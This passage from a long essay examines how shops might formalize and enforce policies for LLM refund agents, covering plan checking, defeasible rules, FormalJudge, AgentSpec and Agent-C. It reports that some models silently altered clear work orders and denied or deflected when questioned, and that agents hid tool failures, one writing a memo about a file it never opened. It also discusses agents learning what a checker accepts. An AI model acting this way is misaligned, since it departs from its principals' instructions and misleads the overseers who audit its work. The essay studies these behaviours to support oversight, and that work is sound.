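| GPT-4o, with a chance to request a revision | 50% | 69% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more accurate. But each explanation included the answer to whether the plan was correct, and people read it before deciding. In the plain GPT-4o set-up, they decided without that help. Surprisingly, 12% of judgments were still wrong when people already had the answer.

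The comparison between the two planners has a similar problem. Someone who accepted every plan would score 100% with the classical planner and 50% with GPT-4o, so the gap between 88% and 76% is weak evidence of which plans were easier to check.

The 76% figure is the most useful because it gives a rough idea of how well people check short English plans without assistance when half of the plans are faulty. The task was far simpler than most office work, so prose plans are evidently not easy to check either. However, the figure rests on only about 60 judgments because each person checked just two plans.

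Participants trusted the classical planner more than GPT-4o (5.7 versus 4.0 out of 7), even before they learned whether its plans were right. When they could ask GPT-4o for a revision, their trust seemed to rise and their accuracy to fall, though both changes could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, a refund agent that revises its plan on request might win a manager's approval without correcting anything.

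### Judging cases instead of formulas

People make fewer mistakes when judging one sequence of events than when judging everything a formula allows, so a program could ask them about sequences and work out the formula from their answers. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEMIS, a system that does this.

A language model first splits a requirement into parts and translates each part into several candidates in structured English, a restricted form where each sentence corresponds to exactly one formula. For instance, "upon" refers to the first time a condition becomes true, and "whenever" to every time. The user confirms that the parts cover the whole requirement. ARTEMIS then looks for a short trace that some candidates allow and others forbid, and asks the user whether it should be allowed. Each answer eliminates the candidates inconsistent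 with it.

For example, suppose the language model has produced four candidates for the approval rule. They differ in whether the $500 limit applies to the order or to each payment, and in whether they use the weak or the ordinary "until".

| Candidate | A $40 order, paid without approval | A $620 order, paid as $310 and $310, then approved |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the order, weak until | allowed | forbidden |
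| Limit on each payment, weak until | allowed | allowed |
| Limit on the order, ordinary until | forbidden | forbidden |
| Limit on each payment, ordinary until | forbidden | allowed |

If the manager says that the first case is fine and the second is not, only the first candidate remains, and the manager has chosen between W and U without seeing either symbol. Vernie and Grabmair's method finds cases on which two translations disagree, whereas ARTEMIS looks for the case that divides many translations most evenly. If each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, a user who starts with n candidates needs about log₂ n answers.

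Mendoza and colleagues tested ARTEMIS on 218 requirements for medical ventilators, aircraft, robots and other equipment. The hardest requirement needed 11 traces with ARTEMIS and 93 with LTLTalk, an earlier system that compares candidates two at a time. For requirements with more than ten candidates, ARTEMIS needed 2.5 times fewer traces on average. The traces were short, with about three steps and three variables each.

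The test used a program in place of human users. The program answered every question according to an expert's formula, so it never made a mistake. A manager will make some mistakes, and each one can permanently eliminate the right candidate. If a manager judges each trace correctly with probability 0.97, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging 11 traces correctly is 0.97¹¹ ≈ 0.72. Asking fewer questions reduces this risk, but a system that never asks about the same point twice cannot detect a wrong answer.

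The right formula also has to be among the candidates. For 14% of the requirements, the language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced no acceptable formula in up to 1,000 attempts. For the comparison of traces, Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the candidates, which a shop could not do. Newer models would probably fail on fewer requirements, but ARTEMIS, like Vernie and Grabmair's method, cannot reveal an error that all the candidates share.

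A shop that uses such a system should therefore repeat a few questions in different words and add cases of its own. For example, before anyone formalizes the policy, the manager can write down that refunding a $620 order in two halves without approval is forbidden. A program can then test the finished formula against that case.

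## What formal languages leave out, and mixed designs

The manager can write test cases for the $500 limit because the shop already knows how it wants the limit applied. The shop doesn't have the same clarity about "Use common sense when the shop was clearly at fault", and the formal versions of the refund policy so far omit that sentence. How much the omission matters depends on its cause. The language may lack a construct for the instruction, the model of the shop may lack a concept it needs, or the shop may have left the instruction open on purpose.

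### Missing constructs and missing concepts

The STRIPS core of PDDL cannot express that an approval takes two days, that a parcel is probably lost, or that a quick refund is better than a slow one. Extensions can express these things. PDDL 2.1 adds durations and numbers, PPDDL adds probabilities, and PDDL3 adds preferences. A shop can usually find a language with the construct it needs, but Rosa and colleagues' results with PDDL 2.1 suggest that the richer languages may be harder to translate into.

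Missing concepts are harder to fix. They are a large part of why 45 of the game testers' 90 requests had no PDDL goal. The refund file also has no fact for a call to the shop's support line. Someone could add one in a minute, along with facts for emails, chats and conversations at the counter, but it is hard to know when the list is complete.

John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. His example in *Circumscription* (1980) is crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and however many conditions someone lists, a reader can think of another. A refund payment also requires an open bank account, a working payment network and a currency the bank accepts.

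PDDL avoids the problem by treating an action as possible whenever its listed preconditions hold. McCarthy wanted programs to reach that conclusion by reasoning. His method, circumscription, lets a program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. That assumption is sensible for someone who wants to cross a river, but it doesn't help a program recognise an obstacle that nobody has described.

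### Instructions left open on purpose

People can also disagree about a rule even when they know all the facts. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture", a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann.

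Hart argued that careful drafting can't remove open texture, because lawmakers don't know every combination of circumstances that will arise. This also leaves their aim unsettled. Lawmakers who banned vehicles from a park wanted it to be quiet, but may never have considered whether quiet matters more than children's enjoyment of a toy car. When the case arises, someone has to choose, and the choice makes the aim more definite. Fixing the meaning of "vehicle" in advance gives certainty, but Hart thought it did so by deciding cases before anyone knew what was at stake in them.

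The shop has the same problem with "clearly at fault". It has never decided how far an employee's careless advice binds it, and neither a richer language nor another database field can supply that decision.

### Five ways to formalize one sentence

Suppose a customer's $80 kettle stops working. On day 26 after delivery, she calls the support line, and an employee tells her to wait while the shop asks the manufacturer about a free repair. Nobody calls back, and on day 34 she asks for a refund. The order is too small to need a manager's approval, so the agent can rely only on the deadline and the sentence about common sense.

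**If the sentence is deleted**, the agent refuses, because `in-time` is false and so no valid plan contains a payment. The auditor sees a refusal that complies with the policy. No rule refers to support calls, so the record may not mention this one, and the auditor would then have no sign that anything went wrong.

The shop could use a **measurable proxy**, such as extending the deadline to 45 days if its log shows a support call about the order in the first 30. The kettle's owner gets her money, but so does someone who called on day 20 about an invoice. A customer who heard the same advice at the counter gets nothing. The auditor can check every case exactly, but only against a rule that approximates what the shop meant. Once customers know the rule, anyone can gain 15 days by calling on day 29.

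**Add a preference with a penalty.** In PDDL3, a modeller can mark a condition as a preference, which a plan may violate at a cost. The shop could turn both the deadline and the goal into preferences:

```
; in the action pay-refund
:precondition (and (requested ?o) (identified ?o)
                   (imply (large ?o) (approved ?o))
                   (preference on-time (in-time ?o)))

; in the task file
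(:goal (preference helped (refunded order-80)))
(:metric minimize (+ (* 5 (is-violated on-time))
                     (* 3 (is-violated helped))))
```

A late payment carries a penalty of 5 and an unpaid request carries a penalty of 3, so the plan with the lowest penalty is to do nothing. If the shop swaps the numbers, the lowest-penalty plan is to pay the kettle's owner and everyone else who asks late, even on day 300. The penalties reflect how much the shop dislikes late refunds, but this case depends on whose fault the delay was, which the file doesn't record. The auditor also loses a clear verdict, because a plan that violates a preference is still valid. A validator would accept any late payment and report its penalty, and someone would have to explain why the penalties are 5 and 3.

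**Write a defeasible rule.** A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger rule overrides it:

```
r1: late(o)                   =>  refuse(o)
r2: late(o), told_to_wait(o)  =>  pay(o)
r2 > r1
```

The last line gives r2 priority, so the kettle's owner gets a refund and a customer who merely forgot doesn't. The auditor can see which rule decided the case and which one it overrode, and the shop can add exceptions without changing r1. But someone has to write each exception. If the shop's website was down from day 29 to day 33, customers who tried to use it are refused until someone adds r3. Under r2, a customer whom the shop told on day 2 to wait until the weekend also gets a refund.

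McCarthy later proposed a more general form, in which the shop refuses a late request unless the case is abnormal: late(o) ∧ ¬ab(o) → refuse(o). Here, ab allows for exceptions that nobody has listed. However, under circumscription, a program assumes as few abnormal cases as the facts allow, so it would treat the website failure as normal until a rule made it abnormal.

**The formal model can include a fact that requires judgment.** The payment action could require `(or (in-time ?o) (shop-at-fault ?o))`, with a person or a language model deciding whether the shop was at fault. The table shows how all these versions handle four customers who ask for a refund on day 34.

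| Version | Told by phone to wait | Forgot | Called about an invoice | Website was down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the shop would probably want | pay | refuse | refuse | pay |
| Sentence deleted | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Proxy: a logged call | pay | refuse | pay | refuse |
| Preference, late payment costs more | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Preference, unpaid request costs more | pay | pay | pay | pay |
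| Defeasible rule | pay | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Judged fact | depends on the judge | depends on the judge | depends on the judge | depends on the judge |

The judged fact is the only version that could get all four right, but no program can check the judgment. This version also reduces the sentence to a yes or no with one fixed consequence, whereas a person using common sense might offer a repair, a voucher or half the money.

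The auditor can still see who made the judgment, when, and whether the payment came afterwards. A second person could also judge a sample of cases without seeing the first verdict. Some disagreement is to be expected, as with Amazon's return policy. The shop could use the rate at which people disagree with each other to decide how often a model may disagree with them.

### The argument for judgment

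Under the closed-world assumption, a formal policy produces an answer even in unforeseen cases, so the kettle's owner receives a refusal that nobody at the shop chose. This is the best reason to keep the sentence in prose. A language model that reads it can take into account that the shop caused the delay and what the deadline is for, as a good clerk would.

OpenAI's updated Model Spec of October 2026, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, relies on judgment for much the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the argument that a model limited to following instructions literally fails in the cases people did not fully anticipate, which are the cases where they most need its abilities.

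Prose can also close loopholes in advance. Mowshowitz notes a new instruction for GPT not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An agent that understood this instruction would not use `split-payment` to avoid the manager, even though nobody had forbidden that action by name.

In Constantin's (2026) summary of the update, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, models should grasp what people want "rather than follow instructions word for word". The passages that Mowshowitz quotes and describes are more cautious. In them, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction, and a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's control. If a model thinks someone would reconsider on reflection, it should raise the matter with them rather than treat its prediction as a decision they have already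 made.

For the refund agent, this suggests telling a manager about the support call. OpenAI's argument for judgment therefore supports using discretion to notice a problem more than to settle it. The argument also describes an aim, as OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

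### The auditor's difficulty

An auditor who asks the agent to justify its decision about the kettle could receive any of these answers:

- It paid in full, because the customer missed the deadline on the shop's advice.
- It refused, because the employee said nothing about the deadline, so the shop was not *clearly* at fault.
- It paid half, because both sides contributed to the delay.
- It sent a voucher, which respects the deadline and keeps the customer.

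All four fit the sentence about common sense, so the auditor can't call any of them a violation.

Lawyers call such an instruction a standard and contrast it with a rule. In 1992, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow wrote that a rule's content is set before people act and a standard's is set afterwards. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes Claude's constitution as mostly broad standards, and treats this choice as much more important than a matter of drafting style. When a court interprets a standard, it publishes reasons that can guide later cases. A refund agent would interpret one privately for each customer, and might never apply the same reasoning twice.

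The difficulty grows if the agent doesn't mention that it used its own judgment. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear work orders, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 42.8% of the orders and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%.

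Those instructions were clear, so they left the models less room for interpretation than "common sense" would leave the refund agent. The test used written drafts, and an agent that makes payments may behave differently. But the gap between models suggests that an auditor can't assume a given model will disclose when it departs from its instructions. Asking afterwards is also unreliable. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes over four turns, the model admitted to substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of cases. In 20.0%, it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats.

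OpenAI had itself defended explicit rules in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), seven months before the October update. It argues that a public rule helps people tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or intended. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate and the model would make every decision. OpenAI adds that ambiguity becomes a bigger problem as models become more capable, although it doesn't expect explicit rules to cover everything that matters.

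Askell and Carlsmith also favour clear rules where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. This applies to the refund agent: if customers know that it accepts "your support line told me to wait", they can claim this whether or not it happened.

### Worked examples and controlled English

The Model Spec is already a mixed design. OpenAI's March post describes a few hard rules that nobody outside the company can override and a larger set of defaults. Some defaults, such as truthfulness, change only on explicit instruction, so the change stays visible. The shop could treat the 30-day deadline as this kind of default, which the agent may set aside only by recording an exception. The Spec also includes short examples, often of cases near a decision boundary. The shop could list the kettle as a case where it pays and the invoice call as one where it doesn't, and add each new case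 a manager settles.

Engineers who write safety requirements often use controlled English instead. Alistair Mavin and colleagues at Rolls-Royce introduced the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) in 2009, after using it to rewrite part of the airworthiness regulations for aircraft engines. Every EARS requirement follows one of a few patterns, most marked by a keyword.

| Pattern | Meaning | Example |
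|---|---|---|
| no keyword | applies always | The agent shall record every payment. |
| While … | applies as long as a state lasts | While a manager's decision is pending, the agent shall make no payment on the order. |
| When … | applies when an event occurs | When a customer requests a refund, the agent shall check the customer's identity. |
| If … then | responds to something unwanted | If the manager refuses, then the agent shall send a refusal. |
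| Where … | applies if an optional feature is present | Where the shop accepts gift returns, the agent shall refund the buyer. |

EARS patterns require the writer to state when a rule applies, and a clerk can read them without training. But EARS doesn't define the words inside a pattern, so "When the shop was clearly at fault, the agent shall use common sense" is a well-formed requirement even though no program can check it.

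FRET, a tool from NASA, gives its sentences an exact meaning. A sentence has fields for its scope, condition, component, timing and response, and the tool translates it into temporal logic. The approval rule could be:

```
whenever large_payment the refund_agent shall immediately satisfy approved
```

Here `approved` becomes true when a manager agrees and stays true for that order. The word "immediately" means it must be true at the same step as the payment. If the writer leaves the timing out, FRET defaults to "eventually", and the rule then allows approval to come after the payment. FRET also shows a sentence's meaning as a diagram and lets the writer try it on example traces, which should help because people judge single traces much better than formulas.

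FRET's grammar would also accept a variable called `shop_at_fault`, and the tool leaves the writer to define when it is true. Controlled English therefore still requires that judgment, but confines it to a named variable that a reviewer can find.

### Labelled judgments and formal limits

In a workflow, the shop can give that word a step of its own. A labelled judgment step resembles SemTalk's agentic tasks, but it also fixes what the judge may consult, which answers are possible and who is responsible:

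```
judgment:    did the shop cause the delay?
evidence:    support calls and messages about this order
answers:     yes / no / refer to a manager
made by:     the agent up to $100, otherwise a manager
must quote:  the passage it relies on
```

A program can check that the step came before the payment, that the right party gave one of the three answers, and that the quoted passage occurs in the evidence. It can't check whether the passage supports the answer, but a dispute over that concerns one line from a phone call and is much easier to settle than a dispute over whether the agent showed common sense. If the support line keeps no transcripts, the last field stays empty, and the auditor knows which judgments rest only on the customer's word.

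The shop could instead give the agent a broad goal in prose, such as "treat customers fairly", and surround it with formal limits like Sterling's invariants or the constraints in a declarative workflow. An auditor can calculate how much protection these limits give without assessing individual cases. If the payment tool allows late refunds of at most $100 each and $1,000 a week in total, the agent's poor judgment can't cost the shop more than $1,000 a week in late refunds, however persuasive the customers are.

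But limits on payments protect only the shop. An agent that refuses every late request, including the one for the kettle, satisfies all of these limits. To protect customers, the shop also has to limit refusals, for example by requiring a person to review any refusal where the customer blames the shop. The harness then also has to judge whether a customer is blaming the shop, though this is easier than judging whether the complaint is justified.

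### Recording what a step is for

A shop can narrow an agent's discretion by writing down the purpose of each rule in advance. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) takes this approach on a larger scale, explaining the company's intentions and reasons in detail. Suppose the shop records that the refund deadline exists to let it return faulty stock to suppliers within 60 days. A refund on day 34 fits that purpose, but one on day 70 does not. A specific purpose rules out some explanations that "common sense" allows, and because the shop recorded it beforehand, the agent can't invent it to suit the outcome.

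People rarely state such things unprompted. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, built an interface that asks people which parts of their instructions to a robot they care about. It has five phases:

1. The user describes the task in ordinary language.
2. The user builds a list of steps from ready-made actions, such as moving to a room or picking up an object.
3. A program removes steps that the robot can infer from later ones. For instance, delivering ibuprofen implies fetching it. The user can restore any of them.
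4. For each remaining step, the user marks whether the robot must perform that exact action or only achieve its outcome.
5. The user groups steps whose order doesn't matter.

The fourth phase would be useful to the shop's auditor. If the manager marks the approval step as an exact action, the request must be looked at by a manager, whereas marking only the outcome would also allow approval by another route, such as a deputy's signature.

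Li and Porfirio tested the interface online with 61 people, using a simulated hospital. They gave about half of them a goal to convey (a patient needs ibuprofen and a doctor needs an X-ray file) and let the others choose their own tasks. The third phase cut the lists roughly in half, from 9.5 steps to 4.5 for the set task and from 5.9 to 3.1 for the chosen ones. The shorter instructions also worked better when the researchers moved objects around the hospital. For the set task, the robot then needed an average of 25.1 steps to carry out people's original lists, and 17.8 after the fourth phase.

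The study also suggests that wording is a poor guide to intent. Among people who chose their own task, only 43% grouped their steps in a way that matched even one of their own ordering words, such as "then" or "and". An agent that reads "check the customer's identity, then ask a manager" as a strict order may impose a sequence the writer didn't intend.

The interface did little to catch errors. In the assigned task, 21 of 28 people produced instructions that achieved both goals, and letting them review the program's choices did not change that number. Li and Porfirio warn that a mistaken step can enter the final version unnoticed. The interface also handles only sequences without branches, so it couldn't represent the branch at $500. Nobody tested whether a second person could use the result to audit the robot.

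Distill records which steps matter, but not why. One participant wanted medication to go to the doctor, not the patient, "to avoid liability", a reason an auditor would want to know. The participant gave it in an optional comment box, and the specification the robot receives has no field for it.

### Facts from a model, verdict from a solver

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a solver to review an agent's trace after the agent has run. The model first breaks the instruction into small yes-or-no questions, each answerable from a limited part of the trace. Ordinary code extracts what it can, such as prices and dates, and the model answers the rest. The model then uses Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, to write the rule that connects the answers, and the solver Z3 determines whether the rule holds.

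In their introductory example, a user asks for a trip to Paris within $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. The budget rule passes, but the date rule fails:

flight booked → check-in date ≥ arrival date

The verdict is right, but the formula doesn't match the request. It would also accept a hotel booking that starts on 20 March, four days after the traveller lands, and the solver can't detect the mismatch.

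The researchers tested the method on traces from seven agents, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model. The table gives the accuracy of three ways to review a trace, averaged over the agents.

| Test | Model judges directly | Model writes a Python check | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Users' constraints on deliveries and bookings | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
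| Hiding that a tool had failed | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

"Accuracy" here mostly means agreement with other language models. The reference labels for unsafe behaviour came from a majority vote of three models, and those for deliveries and bookings came from Claude Opus 4.5 alone. This fits poorly with the paper's premise that language models are unreliable judges of language models. If the judge and the reference models made the same mistake, the judge's answer would be counted as correct.

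The result on hidden failures is the most impressive, and also the easiest to explain. The researchers broke the agents' tools and counted a run as deceptive if the agent still gave a substantial answer without admitting the problem. One of FormalJudge's formulas is almost the same definition:

tool error ∧ substantial answer ∧ ¬problem disclosed

The score therefore mainly shows that a model can answer those three questions reliably, which is still useful. Even a model with 7 billion parameters exceeded 90% when it reviewed agents ten times its size. In one case, an agent wrote a polished memo about a file it had failed to open. The model that judged the whole trace directly called this honest, even when it reasoned step by step, but asking the narrow questions revealed the missing source.

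It is less clear how much the solver contributes. Zhou and colleagues argue that a Dafny proof gives guarantees that a Python script can't. But in their examples the answers enter the Dafny file as fixed values, so the solver only has to evaluate one short formula, which Python could evaluate just as correctly. The improvement more likely comes from the division into small questions. An appendix describes a comparison in which a model extracts facts and then judges without a solver. That comparison could have settled the question, but the main results don't include it.

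FormalJudge can also return the violated rule to the agent and let it try again. After three rounds of this feedback, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8%. Part of this gain may come from the agent learning what the checker accepts, which is also a risk in LLM-Modulo.

Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the two jobs they leave to the language model, dividing the instruction into questions and answering them. For the kettle, "Did the customer call before day 30?" is a good question because the answer is in the phone log. "Did the employee tell her to wait?" requires interpreting a sentence, but an auditor can read the same sentence and compare interpretations. "Was the shop clearly at fault?" fails Zhou and colleagues' test for a small question because it can't be answered directly from the trace. If the model treats it as a fact anyway, the solver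 will produce an exact verdict from it, and the proof will look the same as one based on the phone log.

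## Whether agents do what structured instructions say

FormalJudge reviews a trace after the agent has finished, when a $620 payment may already have gone out without a manager's approval. The shop can prevent that payment only if the agent does what the formal version prescribes. This is adherence, the last of the five premises.

Whether the agent follows the formal version depends on where the shop puts it. If the shop pastes its BPMN diagram into the agent's prompt, the model may misread or ignore it like any other text. If a workflow engine executes the diagram, the agent can't reach the payment step until the manager has answered, whatever the model writes.

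### Prose, code and flowcharts in the prompt

In *FlowBench*, an early comparison of formats, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) wrote procedures for 51 service and office tasks in prose. GPT-4 converted each procedure into Python-style pseudocode and a flowchart in a text notation, and people checked that the content stayed the same. Models then acted as agents, using the procedures to help customers played by GPT-4. The table shows how often the customer achieved every goal when the agent knew in advance which task it faced.

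| Model | No procedure | Prose | Code | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 31.9% | 41.5% | 37.8% | 40.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 29.8% | 37.0% | 31.3% | 34.9% |

For the two stronger models, having a procedure at all mattered more than its format. Code hardly helped GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest of the three. Flowcharts clearly led only in a narrower test, where the model was given a correct conversation up to that point and had to choose the next tool call. In that test, GPT-4o scored 75.5 with flowcharts and about 69 with prose or code, on a scale that combines precision and recall. Xiao and colleagues concluded that flowcharts offered the best compromise, partly because people without programming experience can edit them.

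That ranking did not hold up well in *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which tried the same three formats on three other sets of procedures. GPT-4o succeeded more often with prose than with code or flowcharts on all three sets. Qwen2-72B, an open model, did better with flowcharts than with prose on two sets and worse on the third. All these models are long out of date, and newer ones may be less sensitive to format.

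Both studies also measured success mainly by whether the customer got what they wanted. An agent can give a customer the $620 refund they wanted without asking the manager, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the agent followed the procedure.

### How explicit to be

Jin directly scored how well the scripted maths tutor mentioned earlier followed its instructions. The tutor has to ask one question, judge the answer, and then ask whether the child wants "MORE" at the same level or a "CHANGE" of difficulty. Jin wrote this procedure at four levels of explicitness, all as English text in the prompt. Level 1 is a few sentences. Level 3 gives the easy and hard modes separate numbered steps, with instructions for moving between them. Level 4 adds steps for waiting, capitalised words such as "MUST", and a list of critical rules.

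Each model went through the same 21-turn script 20 times per level. The score is the share of turns completed before the first mistake.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi4 (14.7 billion parameters) | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Jin attributes this to each model having its own best level of formality, and the prompts suggest an additional explanation. At turn 6, the child types "more" in lower case. Under the level 4 text, the tutor must reject any command other than "MORE" or "CHANGE", and ChatGPT-5 sometimes rejected "more". Because scoring stops at the first mistake, a tutor that rejects it at turn 7 scores 6/21, or about 0.29, regardless of how it would have handled later turns.

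ChatGPT-5 arguably obeyed the text more literally than Jin intended, so some of this apparent failure of adherence is a failure of faithfulness. Similarly, a refund agent told to pay only when the manager replies "APPROVED" might refuse to pay if the manager types "approved".

The level 1 text never tells the tutor to judge the child's answer, although the scoring requires it, so some of the low scores at that level are due to the missing instruction.

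The study used only one small procedure and three models, so it can't show how much formality is best in general. It suggests that a shop should test its exact wording on the model it uses, and repeat the test whenever it changes either.

### Longer operating procedures

Company procedures are longer and messier than Jin's script. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) has 1,811 tasks based on standard operating procedures from ten industries, including customer service, warehouse inspection and patient registration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the procedures and experts checked them. The team at Amazon then made some procedures harder by adding irrelevant background and tools that duplicated one another.

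The researchers tested two kinds of agent. Agents that request tool calls directly completed 27% of the tasks on average. Agents built on ReAct, a method that has the model write out its reasoning before each action, completed 48%. Both kinds worked from the same procedures, so the wording of the procedures can't explain the difference. When the list of tools was much longer than the task required, the agents called a wrong tool nearly every time.

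Some failures on such tasks come from gaps in the instructions. Nandi and colleagues reproduce a real clinic's procedure that requires staff to verify a patient's insurance at two steps but doesn't explain how to do it or why to do it twice. Experienced staff can fill those gaps, but an agent may not be able to.

These scores date from mid-2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. But greater capability doesn't guarantee that agents follow instructions. In the 2026 tests described earlier, three newer models complied with every rejection, while Claude Opus 5.5 often changed clear work orders without reporting the changes.

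### Refusing a step whose conditions are missing

FlowAgent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, combines text in the prompt with software that can refuse a step. Its procedures list the steps that must come before each tool call. Large refunds might look like this:

```
- name: check_identity
  pre: []
- name: get_approval
  pre: []
- name: pay_large_refund
  pre: [check_identity, get_approval]
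```

The rest of the procedure mixes English with pseudocode. Before the model chooses its next step, the software gives it a list of the steps that are not yet available. The model can still choose one of these, but the software then rejects the choice and the model has to choose again.

A message to the customer can have prerequisites too. In Shi and colleagues' example, a hospital's agent cannot announce the result of a booking before calling the booking tool. A shop could use the same kind of prerequisite to stop its agent from telling customers that a refund is on its way when it isn't.

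With GPT-4o, FlowAgent beat all three prompt-only formats on two of the three sets of procedures. On the third, plain prose did slightly better, at 34.6% compared with 32.8%. FlowAgent's lead grew when simulated users changed their minds, skipped steps or dodged questions. With these users, it succeeded in 32.0% of conversations on the researchers' own set of procedures, compared with 18.2% for the best prompt-only format. However, FlowAgent's own success rate fell by more than half, from 67.7% with cooperative users.

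Shi and colleagues then removed the two kinds of control in turn, again with difficult users. The starting figures differ from those in the main comparison, so only the changes are informative.

| Set of procedures | Notice and refusal | Notice only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | 57.3% | 55.7% | 43.8% |
| STAR | 22.2% | 20.8% | 12.5% |
| SGD | 16.7% | 8.3% | 7.7% |

On two of the sets, most of the benefit came from the notice, which the model can ignore. An auditor would still want the refusal, because only that prevents a payment before the manager has been asked. The list of prerequisites also seems to record only that a step took place. If so, asking the manager would unlock the payment even if the manager said no.

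### Rules that run alongside the agent

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules that can test more than whether an earlier step happened. Each rule has an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. The approval rule could be:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger pay_refund
check
  order_total_over_500
  !manager_approved
enforce
  user_inspection
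end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before the agent calls `pay_refund`, the software checks both conditions. If both are true, it pauses and asks a person whether to continue. It could instead stop the agent, perform a set action, or have the model reconsider. A manager could read this rule, but each condition is the name of a Python function, so someone also has to check that `order_total_over_500` adds up the whole order.

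Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control household robots or drive cars. In the coding test, the agent tried to run 422 programs after receiving risky instructions, and AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of them. For two of the 25 types of risk, the agent's programs did not contain the fault that the instruction asked for. Excluding those programs, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

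The rules stopped every hazardous robot task in the test, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They also prevented every traffic violation in eight driving scenarios. However, people had written or adapted the rules for the dangers in the tests. These results show that the language can express a rule against a known danger, but a shop would also encounter situations that the person who wrote its rules never considered.

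When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the risky robot tasks, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. A newer model would probably write better rules.

### Enforcing the order of tool calls

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present, is designed for rules about sequences of calls. In its notation, the approval rule might read:

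```
before(
  pay_refund(order_id=order), state(order_total(order)) > 500,
  a:get_approval(order_id=order), output(a) == "approved"
)
```

The rule allows a refund on an order worth more than $500 only if an earlier approval request for the same order returned "approved". The term `state` looks up the order's total in the shop's database, so splitting the payment into two payments of $310 would not avoid the rule.

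Whenever the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the trace so far. Let τ be a logical description of that trace and Ψ the rules. The solver Z3, which FormalJudge also uses, tests whether

τ ∧ Ψ

is satisfiable, meaning that the trace could still continue in a way that keeps all the rules. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. A rule such as "every request gets an answer" doesn't block anything while the agent is working, because an answer could still come. Agent-C repeats the test when the agent tries to finish.

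With an open model, Agent-C can interrupt a call partway through and regenerate only the faulty part. Commercial providers don't reveal the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C requests a whole new call from their models. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error without changing anything in the shop's systems.

Kamath and colleagues used the retail and airline tasks from τ-bench and added 34 adversarial tasks, in which a customer tries to get something the policy forbids. The table gives the results for two commercial models.

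| | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed policy, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 93.0% | 100% |
| Followed policy, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 70.0% | 100% |
| Followed policy, adversarial retail | 70.6% | 100% | 23.5% | 100% |
| Followed policy, adversarial airline | 78.4% | 100% | 47.1% | 100% |
| Followed policy and completed the task, retail | 71.0% | 73.6% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
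| Followed policy and completed the task, airline | 38.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

In the paper's headline figures, policy compliance rises from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures pool all 199 tasks, including the adversarial ones. For ordinary retail customers, the models already followed the policy more than 90% of the time. The gain in completed tasks is also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports that GPT-5's completion rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%, but if each ordinary task counts equally, it rose from 61.0% to 64.3%.

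Still, enforcement did not make either model less useful. Other safeguards were less successful when Kamath and colleagues tried them on the retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model.

| Safeguard | Followed policy | Followed policy and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard (a language model judges each call) | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
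| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

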